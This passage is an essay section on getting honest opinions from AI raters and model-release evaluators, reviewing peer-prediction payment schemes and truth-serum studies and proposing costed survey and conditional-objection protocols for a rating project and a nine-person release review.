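Here s₁ is 1 if the rater chooses A and −1 if she chooses B. Similarly, s₂ is 1 if the first colleague prefers C to B, s₃ is 1 if the second prefers C to A, and each is −1 otherwise. Suppose she expects 60 per cent of colleagues to prefer C to B and 40 per cent to prefer C to A. She then expects 0.4 points for reporting A and −0.4 for reporting B. If everyone clicks at random, the average payment is zero, so raters no longer gain by coordinating that way.

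Chen and colleagues tested the rule on an existing set of sushi rankings by 249 people. More than 75 per cent of them would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But they didn't know they would be scored this way when they ranked the sushi, so the test can't show whether the payment makes people more honest. Chen and colleagues also chose a fairly uniform group, women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan, because the method assumes that people's tastes are broadly alike. They warn that it may fail on polarised questions such as politics, and it ignores any reason to lie other than the payment. Raters who hide their views are likely to be answering polarised questions and to have other reasons to lie.

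Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to paying for agreement, this time on rankings of several items. A rater earns more for each pair of items that she and a randomly chosen colleague put in the same order. The paper proves that honesty pays best if, whatever a rater has seen, she thinks a colleague is more likely than not to agree with her about any given pair. This assumption is reasonable when raters start with no idea which answer others will prefer. It fails in pluralistic ignorance, where a rater may like the answer with the safety warning but believe that most raters don't. They tested the method on simulated data and the same sushi dataset.

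*Carrot and Stick* assumes raters care only about their average payment, but a rater who needs steady work may prefer a small, safe sum to a larger, risky one. Companies also like to pay only the best scorers. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), for instance, gave a $5 "honesty bonus" to the tenth of participants who scored highest on a simplified truth serum. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) designed a payment for two-option questions that favours honesty under any rule that pays more for a higher score. They found that no earlier method naturally did so without strong assumptions. The payment in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* also favours honesty for raters who dislike risk, provided they expect colleagues to agree with them more often than not.

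*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses language models in place of people. A model earns a higher score when its answers help a second model predict a third model's answer. None of these studies appears to have tested its payment on working RLHF raters, and *Effort-aware Fairness* used its truth serum with people answering questions about fairness. For now, a company has better reason to use the two questions than the payments. It can pay everyone the same for their opinion and offer a bonus only for accurate predictions, which it can check.

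### How to break a false consensus

When a private survey finds that people misjudge one another's views, the simplest remedy is to publish the result, as the researchers did in Riyadh. The company should decide, before it sees the figures, to publish them. If it announces only surprising results, staff will soon learn that no announcement means no hidden dissent.

How the company collects reasons also affects what the published figure means. In *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 198,275 votes on who should become a Wikipedia administrator. Editors voted publicly over about a week and could give a reason. Later voters added less evidence and more often wrote comments such as "per nom" (they agreed with the nominator). This pattern was linked to how much others had already written, and a more lopsided tally didn't make it worse. The editors still chose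 capable administrators, as far as the study could measure, but a 95 per cent majority represented less independent checking than it seemed to. A company that wants to know how many people examined a model for themselves should collect each person's reasons before showing them anyone else's.

Publishing doesn't help people who already know that their colleagues agree but don't want to object first. They could make *conditional commitments*, promises to object openly only if enough others do. Each person gives a signed objection to someone they all trust, with a condition such as "use my name if at least four others sign". The trusted person publishes all the names at once when the conditions are met, and otherwise publishes nothing.

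In the second version of the nine-evaluator example, the departing colleague objected and nobody followed, because each of the others was waiting for at least two people to speak, and the most cautious was waiting for six. If all nine had signed conditional objections, each would have had eight others alongside them, enough to meet every condition.

The method removes the fear of standing alone, but it doesn't protect people from a manager who is willing to punish all nine. It also fails if the person holding the objections leaks them. News of a failed attempt might convince everyone that dissent is rarer than it is. No study appears to have tested the method on an AI release decision.

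Publishing survey results can also silence people. Suppose a survey finds that 85 per cent of staff sincerely think a model is safe. Those who disagree may have assumed they were a third of the company, and then learn they are 15 per cent. Some will reconsider for good reasons, but others may stop talking, as the spiral of silence theory predicts. The company then stops hearing from people who make its discussions more careful and who may be right.

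It can reduce this risk by publishing the minority's reasons as well as its size, and by basing the next step on those reasons. For example, a rule might require a new test whenever two people independently describe the same fault, no matter how many colleagues are satisfied. Dissenters would then have a reason to speak even if they expected to be outvoted.

### A protocol for a rating project

Suppose 200 raters each compare 100 pairs of answers, at three minutes a pair and $20 an hour, for a total of $20,000. Ten of the pairs concern safety, and every rater sees those ten. A university runs the private part of the study and promises to give the client only totals.

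| Step | What it measures | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Offer "no preference", and repeat five pairs for each rater later in the job | Whether raters have settled views | $1,000 |
| 2. Ask about the ten safety pairs privately, in the same words, and repeat five of them | Whether raters tell the client something different from what they think | $3,000 |
| 3. Ask what share of raters will choose each answer in the private survey (about six minutes) | Whether raters misjudge one another | $400 |
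| 4. Pay $5 to the 20 raters with the most accurate predictions | Nothing new, but it encourages careful guesses | $100 |
| 5. Tell a random half the private results, then have everyone rate the ten pairs for the client again | Whether the misjudgement was changing the ratings | $2,000 |

The total is $6,500, plus whatever the university charges. With 200 raters, the private share for each pair has a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points would be easy to see. On a larger project, the company could keep the cost the same by running the check on a random sample of 200 raters.

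Each step can end the search early. If the repeated pairs show that raters have no settled views, the company should rewrite the question before looking for hidden views. If private and client ratings match, the company can skip the fifth step. If those ratings differ but raters predict one another well, the company should look for what the raters fear, starting with how it screens and dismisses them.

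### A protocol for a release review

The nine evaluators are too few for the Bayesian truth serum, randomised response or a list experiment. They need someone they trust from outside the team to collect their answers.

| Step | What it measures | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each evaluator privately writes a verdict, the main reason for it, and a guess at how many of the nine would call the release unsafe | Private views and beliefs about colleagues | 3 hours |
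| 2. The outsider shares the count and all the reasons at once, without names | Nothing new, but it corrects mistaken beliefs | 2.5 hours |
| 3. The team discusses the reasons, and the manager speaks last | What people will say openly | 2 hours more than usual |
| 4. Each evaluator privately gives a second verdict | Whether the discussion changed minds | 45 minutes |
| 5. Anyone still worried can leave a conditional objection | Whether people would object together | 1 hour |

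That comes to a little over nine hours of staff time, including the outsider's. If an evaluator privately calls the release unsafe both times but supports it in the meeting, she is hiding her view. If her private verdict changes too, the discussion probably persuaded her, though she may have stopped trusting the outsider.

The manager should put both private counts in the minutes, along with every reason for doubt that the team didn't answer. An executive who reads "six of nine had doubts before the meeting, and four still do" can ask about those doubts, which "no objections" would have hidden.
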